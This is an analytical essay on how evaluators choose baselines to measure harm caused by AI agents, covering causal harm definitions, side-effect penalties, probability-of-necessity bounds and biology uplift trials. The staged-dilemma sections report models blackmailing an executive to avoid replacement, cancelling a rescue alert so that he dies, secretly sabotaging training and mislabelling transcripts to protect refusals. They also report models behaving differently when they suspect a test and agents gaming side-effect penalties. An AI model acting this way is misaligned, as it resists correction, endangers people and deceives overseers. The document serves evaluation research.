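Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their account, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome leaves the person below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has the Halpern–Pearl sense here, so an action can still be harmful even if a backup cause would have done the same damage. The default level used as the baseline depends on context. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips.

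The two accounts differ on a pair of treatments that Richens and colleagues use to introduce their account. Treatment 1 either cures a patient or does nothing, while Treatment 2 either cures or kills. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern calculate the share of patients each treatment harms.

| | Patients who die | Harmed, per Richens and colleagues | Harmed, per Beckers and colleagues |
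|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment, so they count only the deaths of patients who would have survived untreated.

Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every available alternative and take a cure as the default level. Of the 20% of patients who die after Treatment 1, four in five would have lived if the doctor had chosen Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and harms everyone it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway.

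Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and would seem to do better than one who uses Treatment 2. That would follow if doctors tried only to minimise harm, but Richens and colleagues propose maximising expected utility minus a penalty for harm. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 minus a tenth of the penalty weight, while no treatment scores 0.5 because half of untreated patients survive. A doctor would therefore leave patients untreated only if they were very averse to harm, with a penalty weight above 3.

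The 16% is also problematic because it depends on which other treatments exist. If someone invented a third treatment that cured everyone, Treatment 1 would count as harming 20% of patients, although nothing about it had changed. In a scenario evaluation, the harm attributed to an agent could likewise rise because the evaluators added a better tool that the agent failed to use. That may be what they want if they are asking whether the agent made the best available choice. If they are asking how much the agent added to the background risk, comparing it with a single default is more useful.

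Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which the causal account seems to imply that the wrong person is to blame. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier, who would have died whatever the officer did. But the Halpern–Pearl test lets an evaluator imagine a rescue while assuming that the first sharpshooter still doesn't fire, as he didn't in the actual case. The soldier then lives, so the account implies that the officer harmed him by staying on the bank.

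The causal account handles disputes about which options an AI system had better. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, an autonomous car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Its designers assume the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and Bob suffers a minor injury. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse, and the manufacturer can defend the choice. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If he is right, the car harmed him and that defence fails.

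The formal account shows that the dispute is about which options belong on the list, though it does not resolve whether Bob is right. An evaluator can write this list before the test. In the grid scenario, the list would specify whether an agent that cut off a district could have imported power instead.

### Baselines from research on side effects

AI researchers met the same problem while trying to train agents not to cause unnecessary damage. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe a common method, which reduces the agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline state. A bad baseline penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause or fails to penalize it for changes it did. The researchers, then at DeepMind, tested three baselines by training agents in very simple simulated worlds.

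The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the run began. In one test world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent's only task was to reach a goal square. Once the customer ate the sushi, the world could not return to its starting state, so the agent would be penalized for something the customer did. Under two of the three ways of measuring the change, trained agents avoided this penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

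On the grid, an evaluation using this baseline would count every line that lightning destroyed as harm caused by the agent. It can also understate the agent's responsibility. If a district has no power when the scenario begins, an agent that ignores it receives no penalty because the district's condition hasn't changed.

One baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing for the whole run. Under this baseline, the agent is no longer penalized when the customer eats the sushi, because that would have happened anyway. In another test world, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from it. Under several versions of the penalty, agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break.

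So this baseline can penalise an agent for a rescue and excuse it for any damage that would have happened without it. For example, an agent could prevent the storm from blacking out the region at noon, then cause a blackout itself at four. The final state would match that of an unattended grid that failed in the storm.

**The agent doing nothing from this step on.** The evaluator keeps everything the agent has done so far and removes only its latest action. Agents trained with this baseline left the rescued vase alone, because by the next step the baseline already included the rescue.

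Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step can miss delayed harm. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika on LessWrong, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent did anything more, so the final step looks harmless. The remedy is to predict, at each step, what will happen with and without the latest action, so that the eventual breakage counts against the agent when it lets go of the vase.

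Even with this remedy, the agent has no reason to clean up after itself. Once it has opened the front door to go to the shop, an open door is part of the baseline, so it receives no penalty for leaving the door open. Doing nothing can also be disastrous. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver stops steering, so the baseline at every moment is a crash, and a self-driving car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. A power grid in a severe storm may present a similar problem.

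Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the "do nothing" baseline with a more sensible reference policy, such as following the road, though they note that such a policy is hard to define without referring to a particular task. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, the researcher Alex Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen. Krakovna held that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what ought to happen.

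The baseline in a scenario evaluation could be a human operator. That is a fair comparison if a human would otherwise do the job, but it leaves out harm from mistakes that the agent shares with people. If human operators routinely ignore a certain alarm, an agent that ignores it too won't raise the blackout rate above the baseline. The comparison can also make the agent look worse because of a handicap, for example if the human can telephone the power station and the agent can't.

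An agent that flips switches at random is a much weaker baseline. It can reveal that a scenario is so fragile that almost any activity ends in disaster. But random switching does so much damage that nearly any competent agent will appear to reduce harm by comparison, even one that does worse than the equipment it replaced.

### One agent, opposite verdicts

The grid agent has 30 blackouts per 100 storms. Suppose that in the same storms the grid would have 60 blackouts if left unattended, 25 with human operators, and 90 with random switching.

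| Baseline | Blackouts per 100 storms | The agent's 30, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The grid as it was before the storm | 0 | 30 more |
| Standard controller | 20 | 10 more |
| Human operators | 25 | 5 more |
| Unattended grid | 60 | 30 fewer |
| Random switching | 90 | 60 fewer |

In the same storms, the agent has ten more blackouts than the controller and 30 fewer than an unattended grid. A critic could publish only the first comparison and a developer only the second, and neither would have misreported any run.

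The right baseline depends on the decision. If the utility would keep its controller when it turns the agent down, an unattended grid is irrelevant, because nobody is proposing to leave the grid unattended. If the agent is for a remote network that has no controller and no staff, the unattended grid is the right comparison and the agent is a large improvement. (Developers also use earlier or rival models as baselines, which can have the same effect.)

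"Prevents 30" is also a net figure. The agent may have prevented blackouts in 30 storms and caused none, or it may have prevented them in 60 storms and caused all 30 of its blackouts in storms that an unattended grid would have survived. Both cases give the same blackout rates, so even a very favourable comparison can't rule out that the agent caused the blackout in storm 57.

### The probability of necessity

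Blackout rates alone can only place limits on the probability of necessity (PN), the chance that the lights would have stayed on in storm 57 without the agent. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; originally from 2000) derives those limits. With the standard controller again as the baseline, let n be the number of the agent's 100 storms in which the agent has a blackout and the controller would not have had one. Given n, the two blackout rates determine the other counts.

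| Fate of the storm | Number of storms |
|---|---|
| Blackout under the agent only | n |
| Blackout under both | 30 − n |
| Blackout under the controller only | n − 10 |
| No blackout under either | 80 − n |

None of these numbers can be negative, so n must be at least 10 and at most 30. The agent had 30 blackouts and caused n of them, so the probability of necessity is n ÷ 30, which lies between one third and 1. With p₁ for the rate of harm with the agent and p₀ for the baseline rate, the general limits are:

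max(0, p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

World A (n = 10) and World B (n = 30) are the two ends of this range. If the agent's failures are unrelated to the controller's, the result falls between them. In that case 6 storms would defeat both, n is 24, and the probability of necessity is 80%.

By the same arithmetic, death rates of 20% with Treatment 2 and 50% without it are consistent with the treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. Richens and colleagues reach 10% by assuming that an allergy to the treatment is unrelated to a patient's natural resistance to the disease. Beckers and colleagues rely on a similar assumption to calculate their figure of 16%.

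The limits depend on one assumption, exchangeability, which Tian and Pearl call exogeneity and which evaluators satisfy by assigning storms at random. The limits are "sharp", meaning that no calculation using only the two rates and this assumption could narrow them.

If the agent never prevents a blackout that would have happened under the controller, the third row of the table is zero and the probability of necessity is exactly one third. Tian and Pearl call this further assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". Tian and Pearl consider "attributable fraction" a misnomer because the ratio is purely statistical without both assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

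Evaluators can sometimes show that the no-prevention assumption is false. Suppose operators choose which storms to hand to the agent, and only 15 of 100 comparable storms end in a blackout. If the controller had handled all 100, there would have been 20 blackouts, so the agent must have prevented at least five, ignoring sampling error. A total of 20 or more would not prove the assumption true, because the agent could have prevented some blackouts and caused others.

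Records of this kind can also narrow the limits, sometimes by a lot. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a man who died after taking a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 died without it, so the attributable fraction is only 12.5%. But among people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died.

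According to the trial, if none of those 2,000 people had taken the drug, 28 of them would have died. The 28 non-users who died already account for all of those deaths. Both users who died would therefore have lived without the drug, so the probability of necessity is 100%. This is because terminally ill patients avoided the drug, so the people who chose it were not going to die of their illness. Tian and Pearl made up the numbers to make the point, but the method would work for an agent that has both a randomised test and a record of use in which operators chose when to rely on it.

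Many scenarios have more than two possible outcomes. A storm might cause no outage, a local one or a regional one. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the limits to ordered outcomes like these. An evaluator could then ask how likely it is that a regional outage under the agent would have been only a local one under the controller. With more than two levels, monotonicity still narrows the range but does not in general reduce it to one value.

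### The objection that nobody can observe the counterfactual

In the imagined lawsuit, the drug's manufacturer argues that speculation about whether a patient would have lived is "purely metaphysical" and that the court should ignore it. The objection is serious because World A and World B fit the blackout rates equally well. If no observation of those rates could tell two claims apart, it is fair to ask what choosing between them adds.

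Tian and Pearl reply that data still constrain the answer. For example, the rates rule out the claim that the agent caused only 5 of its 30 blackouts. Combining two kinds of data can narrow the range further, and in the painkiller case it leaves sampling error as the only uncertainty. Unlike courts, evaluators can also rerun a simulated storm.

Another response is to accept the objection and do without individual counterfactuals. Beckers and colleagues describe a recent dispute in medicine about whether to do this. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating a patient if treatment raises the average chance of recovery, which requires only the recovery rates with and without treatment. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that doctors should also consider how many patients the treatment would kill who would otherwise have lived, and should perhaps give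 those deaths extra weight, in keeping with "first, do no harm".

Richens and colleagues favour counterfactual measures of harm. They prove that, for any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, if people care enough about outcomes, some change in the environment will lead an agent maximising that score to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if its developers retrain it there. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and would have done less harm. The proof relies on their own counterfactual measure of harm, so it will not persuade anyone who already rejects that measure.

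An agent's behaviour is also weak evidence of how much harm it expected to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that observers can't determine this from behaviour alone, because different internal models of the world can produce the same behaviour. An evaluator therefore can't settle what would have happened in storm 57 by inferring the agent's forecast from its actions.

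The dispute matters less when the limits alone are enough to make a decision. In the remote network with no controller, the agent has 30 blackouts and an unattended grid would have 60. At worst, the agent causes 30 blackouts and prevents 60, so even a utility that gives nearly twice as much weight to a caused blackout as to a prevented one should install it. If the utility gives three times as much weight to a caused blackout, it should install the agent if the agent caused fewer than 15 and reject it if the agent caused more, but the two blackout rates aren't enough to determine that number.

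## Staged dilemmas with control conditions

Evaluators who write a crisis themselves can also write a control condition, a second version that leaves out the factor they suspect of causing the harm. On the grid, the baseline came from a different operator, but in a staged dilemma the same model usually goes through both versions and only the story changes.

Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind in June 2025. It tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where each model played Alex, an agent that reads the company's email and can send messages without approval. In the main scenario, Alex learns that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and is about to replace Alex with another model. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment, meaning that a model chooses a harmful action that nobody told it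 to take.

### The server room

In a more extreme scenario, Kyle is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, an emergency the AI did not create. An automatic alert goes out to the emergency services, but the AI can cancel alerts. This ability is intended for drills and false alarms. In the prompt, Anthropic forbade any other use and warned that cancelling "may directly impact occupant safety". Kyle's death would stop him from replacing the AI with a model that has different goals.

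If the AI does nothing, rescuers set out. Cancelling the alert therefore interrupts a rescue, like holding back a lifeguard. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model.

| Model | Runs with the alert cancelled, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 |
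| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 0 |

In the control, the AI could still cancel alerts but had no conflict with Kyle, and so no reason to kill him. Anthropic's results exclude every model that cancelled more than 1% of alerts in the control, to filter out models that had misunderstood the scenario.

### What the control isolates

The statement that an AI killed Kyle because he was going to replace it combines two causal claims, that the motive caused the cancellation and that the cancellation caused his death.

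The control condition provides strong evidence that the motive caused the cancellations. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled 94 alerts per 100 with a motive and at most 1 per 100 without one. Ignoring sampling error, the lower bound on the probability of necessity implies that at least 93 in 94 of its cancellations (99%) would not have happened without the motive. For GPT-4.5 Preview, the minimum is 6 in 7 (86%).

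The claim about the death assumes that rescuers would have saved Kyle and that he dies without them. A real crew might arrive too late to save someone in an overheated room with no air. If rescuers saved him half the time, Kyle would die in 50 of 100 runs when nobody touched the alert and in 97 of 100 with DeepSeek-R1 in charge, so the model would have added 47 deaths rather than 94.

The stipulation doesn't matter when testing what a model will do after being told that a man's life is at stake, but it does matter when counting deaths. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported that the models on average "opted to kill Kyle". That fairly describes the choice Anthropic offered them, but the test did not measure how many deaths the choice would cause.

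### Excluding a model or subtracting its control rate

Anthropic reported results for 10 models in the server room scenario and 16 in the blackmail scenario, so the 1% rule may have removed as many as six. Anthropic could instead have kept every model and subtracted its control rate. If a model cancelled 90 of 100 alerts with a motive and 30 of 100 without one, the 1% rule would exclude it from the chart, while subtraction would give it a risk difference of 60 percentage points.

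Exclusion makes the chart easy to read, because the raw rate for each remaining model is within a point of the risk difference. But it hides any model that calls off an ambulance for no reason in 30% of emergencies, which is a serious hazard. Subtraction doesn't establish that the 60 extra cancellations are decisions to let Kyle die, because the model may not understand what cancelling does. It can also understate the motive's effect, since a model that cancels 80% of alerts in the control can rise by only 20 points. Publishing both rates for every model would avoid most of these problems.

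Chance also affects which models a 1% cutoff excludes. If the control had 100 runs too, a model with a true rate of exactly 1% had about a one-in-four chance of cancelling at least twice and being excluded, while a model with a true rate of 3% had about a one-in-five chance of being kept.

For blackmail, Anthropic varied two motives: the threat of replacement, and a conflict between the company's plans and the model's assigned goal of serving American interests. With neither motive, no model blackmailed anyone. (In a similar control for corporate espionage, Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents once in 100 runs.)

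| Model | Blackmail with threat and goal conflict | With threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

A single control with no motives would have made these models look much more alike than they are. The goal conflict was necessary for nearly all of GPT-4.1's blackmail but for little of Claude Opus 4's. But when Anthropic removed the goal conflict, it also removed the instruction to pursue a goal, so either change might explain the 80-point drop for GPT-4.1.

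### Sampling error

The 12-point margin on the grid's 30 blackouts against 20 comes from the standard error of the difference:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) = 0.061

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval, about −2 to 22 points, includes zero, so the agent may be no worse than the controller.

The same formula shows which differences in Anthropic's results could be due to chance. In the server room, Claude Opus 4 cancelled 65 alerts and GPT-4.1 cancelled 54, but the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 25 points, so the data don't establish which model is more dangerous. The gap between either model and its control is far too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell 10 points when the goal conflict was removed, with an interval of about 2 to 18 points. That interval is narrower than the grid's for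 a gap of the same size because rates near 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample.

The formula is unreliable for very small counts. If GPT-4.5 Preview cancelled once in the control, an exact test gives about a 6% chance that two equal rates would produce a split as uneven as 7 to 1. A model that does nothing wrong in 100 runs could still have a true rate of around 3%.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used only 20 runs per model for most of their new scenarios. In one of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. The 95% interval for that rate, by the Wilson method they use, is roughly 34% to 74%. For a model with no sabotage in 20 runs, the interval still extends to 16%. They say 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models.

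These intervals cover variation between runs of the same prompt, but not the uncertainty about wording, which can be larger. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Kyle under Anthropic's standard prompt, but it did so in 12% of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

### Did the design cause the behaviour?

Anthropic tried to leave the models no ethical way out of the dilemma. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that any successor would agree with him. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave.

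In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) argue that such scenarios are weak evidence of how often models would do this elsewhere. They compare the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The trainers of a chimpanzee called Nim believed he was producing sentences, until one of them reviewed the videotapes and found that they had been prompting him without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues worry that a model in an elaborate drama may likewise be responding to cues about what comes next. They suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless cover story, such as instructing a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better.

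Anthropic's controls do not answer this objection, because they remove the motive but keep the rest of the drama. Anthropic concedes in its report that the prompts forced a choice between failure and harm, and that putting the affair next to the shutdown may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where the model uses a detail because the story seems to require it. It responds that it was looking for situations in which safety training fails, and that nobody instructed the models to cause harm. This is a good defence of a limited claim. One contrived scenario is enough to show that a model might cancel a rescue, but not how often it would do so in actual use.

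Adding a control at the end creates a subtler problem. Suppose a researcher writes a scenario that threatens the model, sees no misbehaviour, and keeps rewriting it until a version produces some. She then deletes the threat, and the misbehaviour falls. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) call this circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*. She kept that version because its misbehaviour rate was unusually high, so almost any further edit would probably lower the rate, even one unrelated to the threat.

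Anthropic's study is open to this criticism, but circularity probably explains only part of the result. Anthropic tuned the prompts on Claude models, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, and its rate also fell to zero in the control condition.

Järviniemi and colleagues, also at AISI, designed a larger experiment to avoid the problem. They built 11 test environments, some adapted from Anthropic's, in which they could change 12 features independently. Six were strategic, such as a threat to the AI or a conflict of goals. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. When they needed to make misbehaviour more common, they tried each change on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, so that no combination had an advantage. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

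The results partly support each side. Goal instructions and goal conflicts were among the strongest influences, and 92% of their clear effects were increases in misbehaviour, which agrees with Anthropic. But the non-strategic features explained almost as much of the behaviour as the strategic ones, as the critics would expect if presentation matters a great deal.

Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect. This fits poorly with the natural reading of the server room scenario, that the AI cancels the alert to survive. Järviniemi and colleagues take it as some evidence that models respond more to prominent parts of the story than to consequences. They caution that they often described the threats at length and the chances of success more subtly, so the models may have missed the difference in those chances.

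(They report these effects as odds ratios. On that scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%, since each doubles the odds. An evaluator counting harms would still want the risk difference, which is 1 point in one case and 17 in the other.)

Reversing a motive is a better test than removing it, because the story stays just as dramatic. Lynch and colleagues had models judge transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. Each judge had to label the other model as compliant or non-compliant, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the rate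 fell to 3.3%. Because the transcripts were the same and both prompts mentioned training, the direction of the consequence must have made the difference. The result does not rank Claude against other models, because the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of.

Anthropic has since moved closer to the critics on why the blackmail happened. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in its pretraining text, including science fiction. In a related sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers also blame a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tool use.

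They tested this explanation by changing the training while keeping the scenario the same. An experimental model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after it was trained on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AIs that behave well. So the scenario's design and the model's training were both causes of the blackmail.

### Reruns on newer models

*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of Anthropic's scenarios on 22 models, with 100 runs per condition. Ten of the models were tested on the server room scenario. DeepSeek V3.2 cancelled the alert in every run, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86%, and Kimi K2.6 in only 4%, although Kimi K2.6 blackmailed Kyle in 71% of runs in the blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 took the harmful action in 0% or 1% of runs in every scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sent urgent emails to alert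 other people to Kyle's location, an option that Anthropic's dilemma seems to leave little room for.

Instructions made a large difference to some models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cancelled 91% of alerts by default but only 10–13% when its prompt included a line about not jeopardising human safety.

The server-room runs varied these instructions but kept the motive, so they lack the control that Anthropic used, a version without the motive. This matters most for the weaker models. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, cancelled 11% of alerts. It may have done so because the scenario gave it a motive to get rid of Kyle, or because it misunderstood the tools, and there is no way to tell which without that control.

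A score of zero is also hard to interpret now that the scenarios are public. Kutasov and colleagues report that after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas built like the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, replicated the blackmail and espionage scenarios. The models refused in almost every case, so there was no misbehaviour left for the new prompts to reduce. The paper recommends harder and less public scenarios.

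### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic tested for this by adding an instruction to the blackmail prompt that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of those where it said the situation was real (21.4% of the total) and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in an evaluation (64.8% of the total).

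Comparing these groups doesn't show that believing in the test prevented the blackmail, because the model's own verdict determined which group each run fell into. Runs with more careful reasoning might be likelier both to spot the test and to reject blackmail. Comparing runs with and without the notice gives better evidence, because Anthropic decided when to include it. Based on the published figures, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in somewhere between 16% and 30% of all runs with the notice, depending on what it did when it gave no verdict. Without the notice, the rate was at least 86%. The notice therefore prevented most of the blackmail, though its request to deliberate may have helped as much as the idea that the scenario might be a test.

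Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity as it runs. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, when Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong review, puts the change at 0% to 8%.

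Those 8 points may not all be due to test awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a steering pattern can overlap with one that directly controls refusals. Subtracting the steering pattern could then make a model less likely to refuse, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

Some evaluators have stopped relying on the results. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to report full blackmail and murder scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to judge a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

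Suspicion of being tested could also make a model misbehave more. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, argue that some models misbehave because they sense that researchers are hoping for something interesting. Models that were told they were in real use still classified 15% to 55% of those conversations as evaluations, and prompts written in the style of an AI researcher raised the share by 13 to 27 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 does not fit this account well, since it blackmailed more when it said the situation was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not, which is too little evidence to tell whether the account fits it.

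Test awareness can also distort the control. Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflicts and threats made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to remark that they were being tested, so removing the motive also makes the scenario look less like a test. If suspicion makes a model behave better, the difference in behavior between the two versions understates the motive's effect. If the model is performing for researchers, the difference overstates it.

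## Trials that compare people with and without an AI model

In a staged dilemma, the model takes the harmful action itself, but in the misuse cases that governments worry about, a person who wants to do harm asks a model for help. That person also has a search engine, textbooks and video tutorials, and would have made some progress with those alone. The background risk is what the person could have done without the model, and researchers estimate it with an uplift trial.

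The design comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use AI models. Everyone attempts the same task, a safe stand-in for part of a harmful project, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the models. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Random assignment serves the same purpose here as it did for the storms on the grid.

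The first trials, in 2024, were small and tested written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared 15 teams and found no significant difference between those with and without an AI model. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild improvement, which was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

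### Novices in a laboratory

The trial that matters most took place in a real laboratory, because doing an experiment is much harder than describing one. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks using harmless materials. The three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) modeled the steps a laboratory takes to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The only instructions participants received were the goal of each task and safety training.

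Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

| Task | Uplift in success rate, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
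|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (all three) | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

Every interval includes zero, but the models may still have made a difference. The interval for the core sequence also includes a rise of 6.9 points, which would roughly double the internet group's success rate. So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting such a change. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect.

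The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that AI would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. Both increases are well outside the interval. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

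For the four people who succeeded with AI, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0 to 1. All four may have needed the models, or none of them may have.

Some results hint at a smaller benefit. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of the internet group, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. But attendance came after random assignment, so if the models kept some struggling people from dropping out, or drove others away, comparing the people who stayed is no longer fair. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the same people appear at step after step, so these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. An analysis that Hong and colleagues added after seeing the low completion rates pools all five tasks and estimates that AI made success at a typical task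 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had a similar design, and the AI group tended to do better. But groups of five are too small to show much. Even if four people had succeeded with AI and one without it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

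### Novices at a screen

The results are very different on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 28% on average, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts who had only the internet.

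The headline figure, that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of roughly 3.5.

The assignment was only partly random. The 47 participants who did the coding and other long problems were randomly assigned to a condition. The ten who answered the shorter questions alternated between working with and without AI and picked their tasks from a shared list. Participants also knew whether they had a model, and those told to work without one may have tried less hard. These problems seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as 28% against 5%, but they mean the interval understates the uncertainty.

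The uplift disappeared on the eighth set of problems, where participants with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the research paper that the problem was based on, so nobody had to find it. If that is right, much of the models' benefit on the other sets came from finding information, and people who start with the right document gain less from using a model.

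Both trials used models from mid-2025, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that estimates from written tests should not be compared directly with those from laboratory work, and that future trials should measure planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

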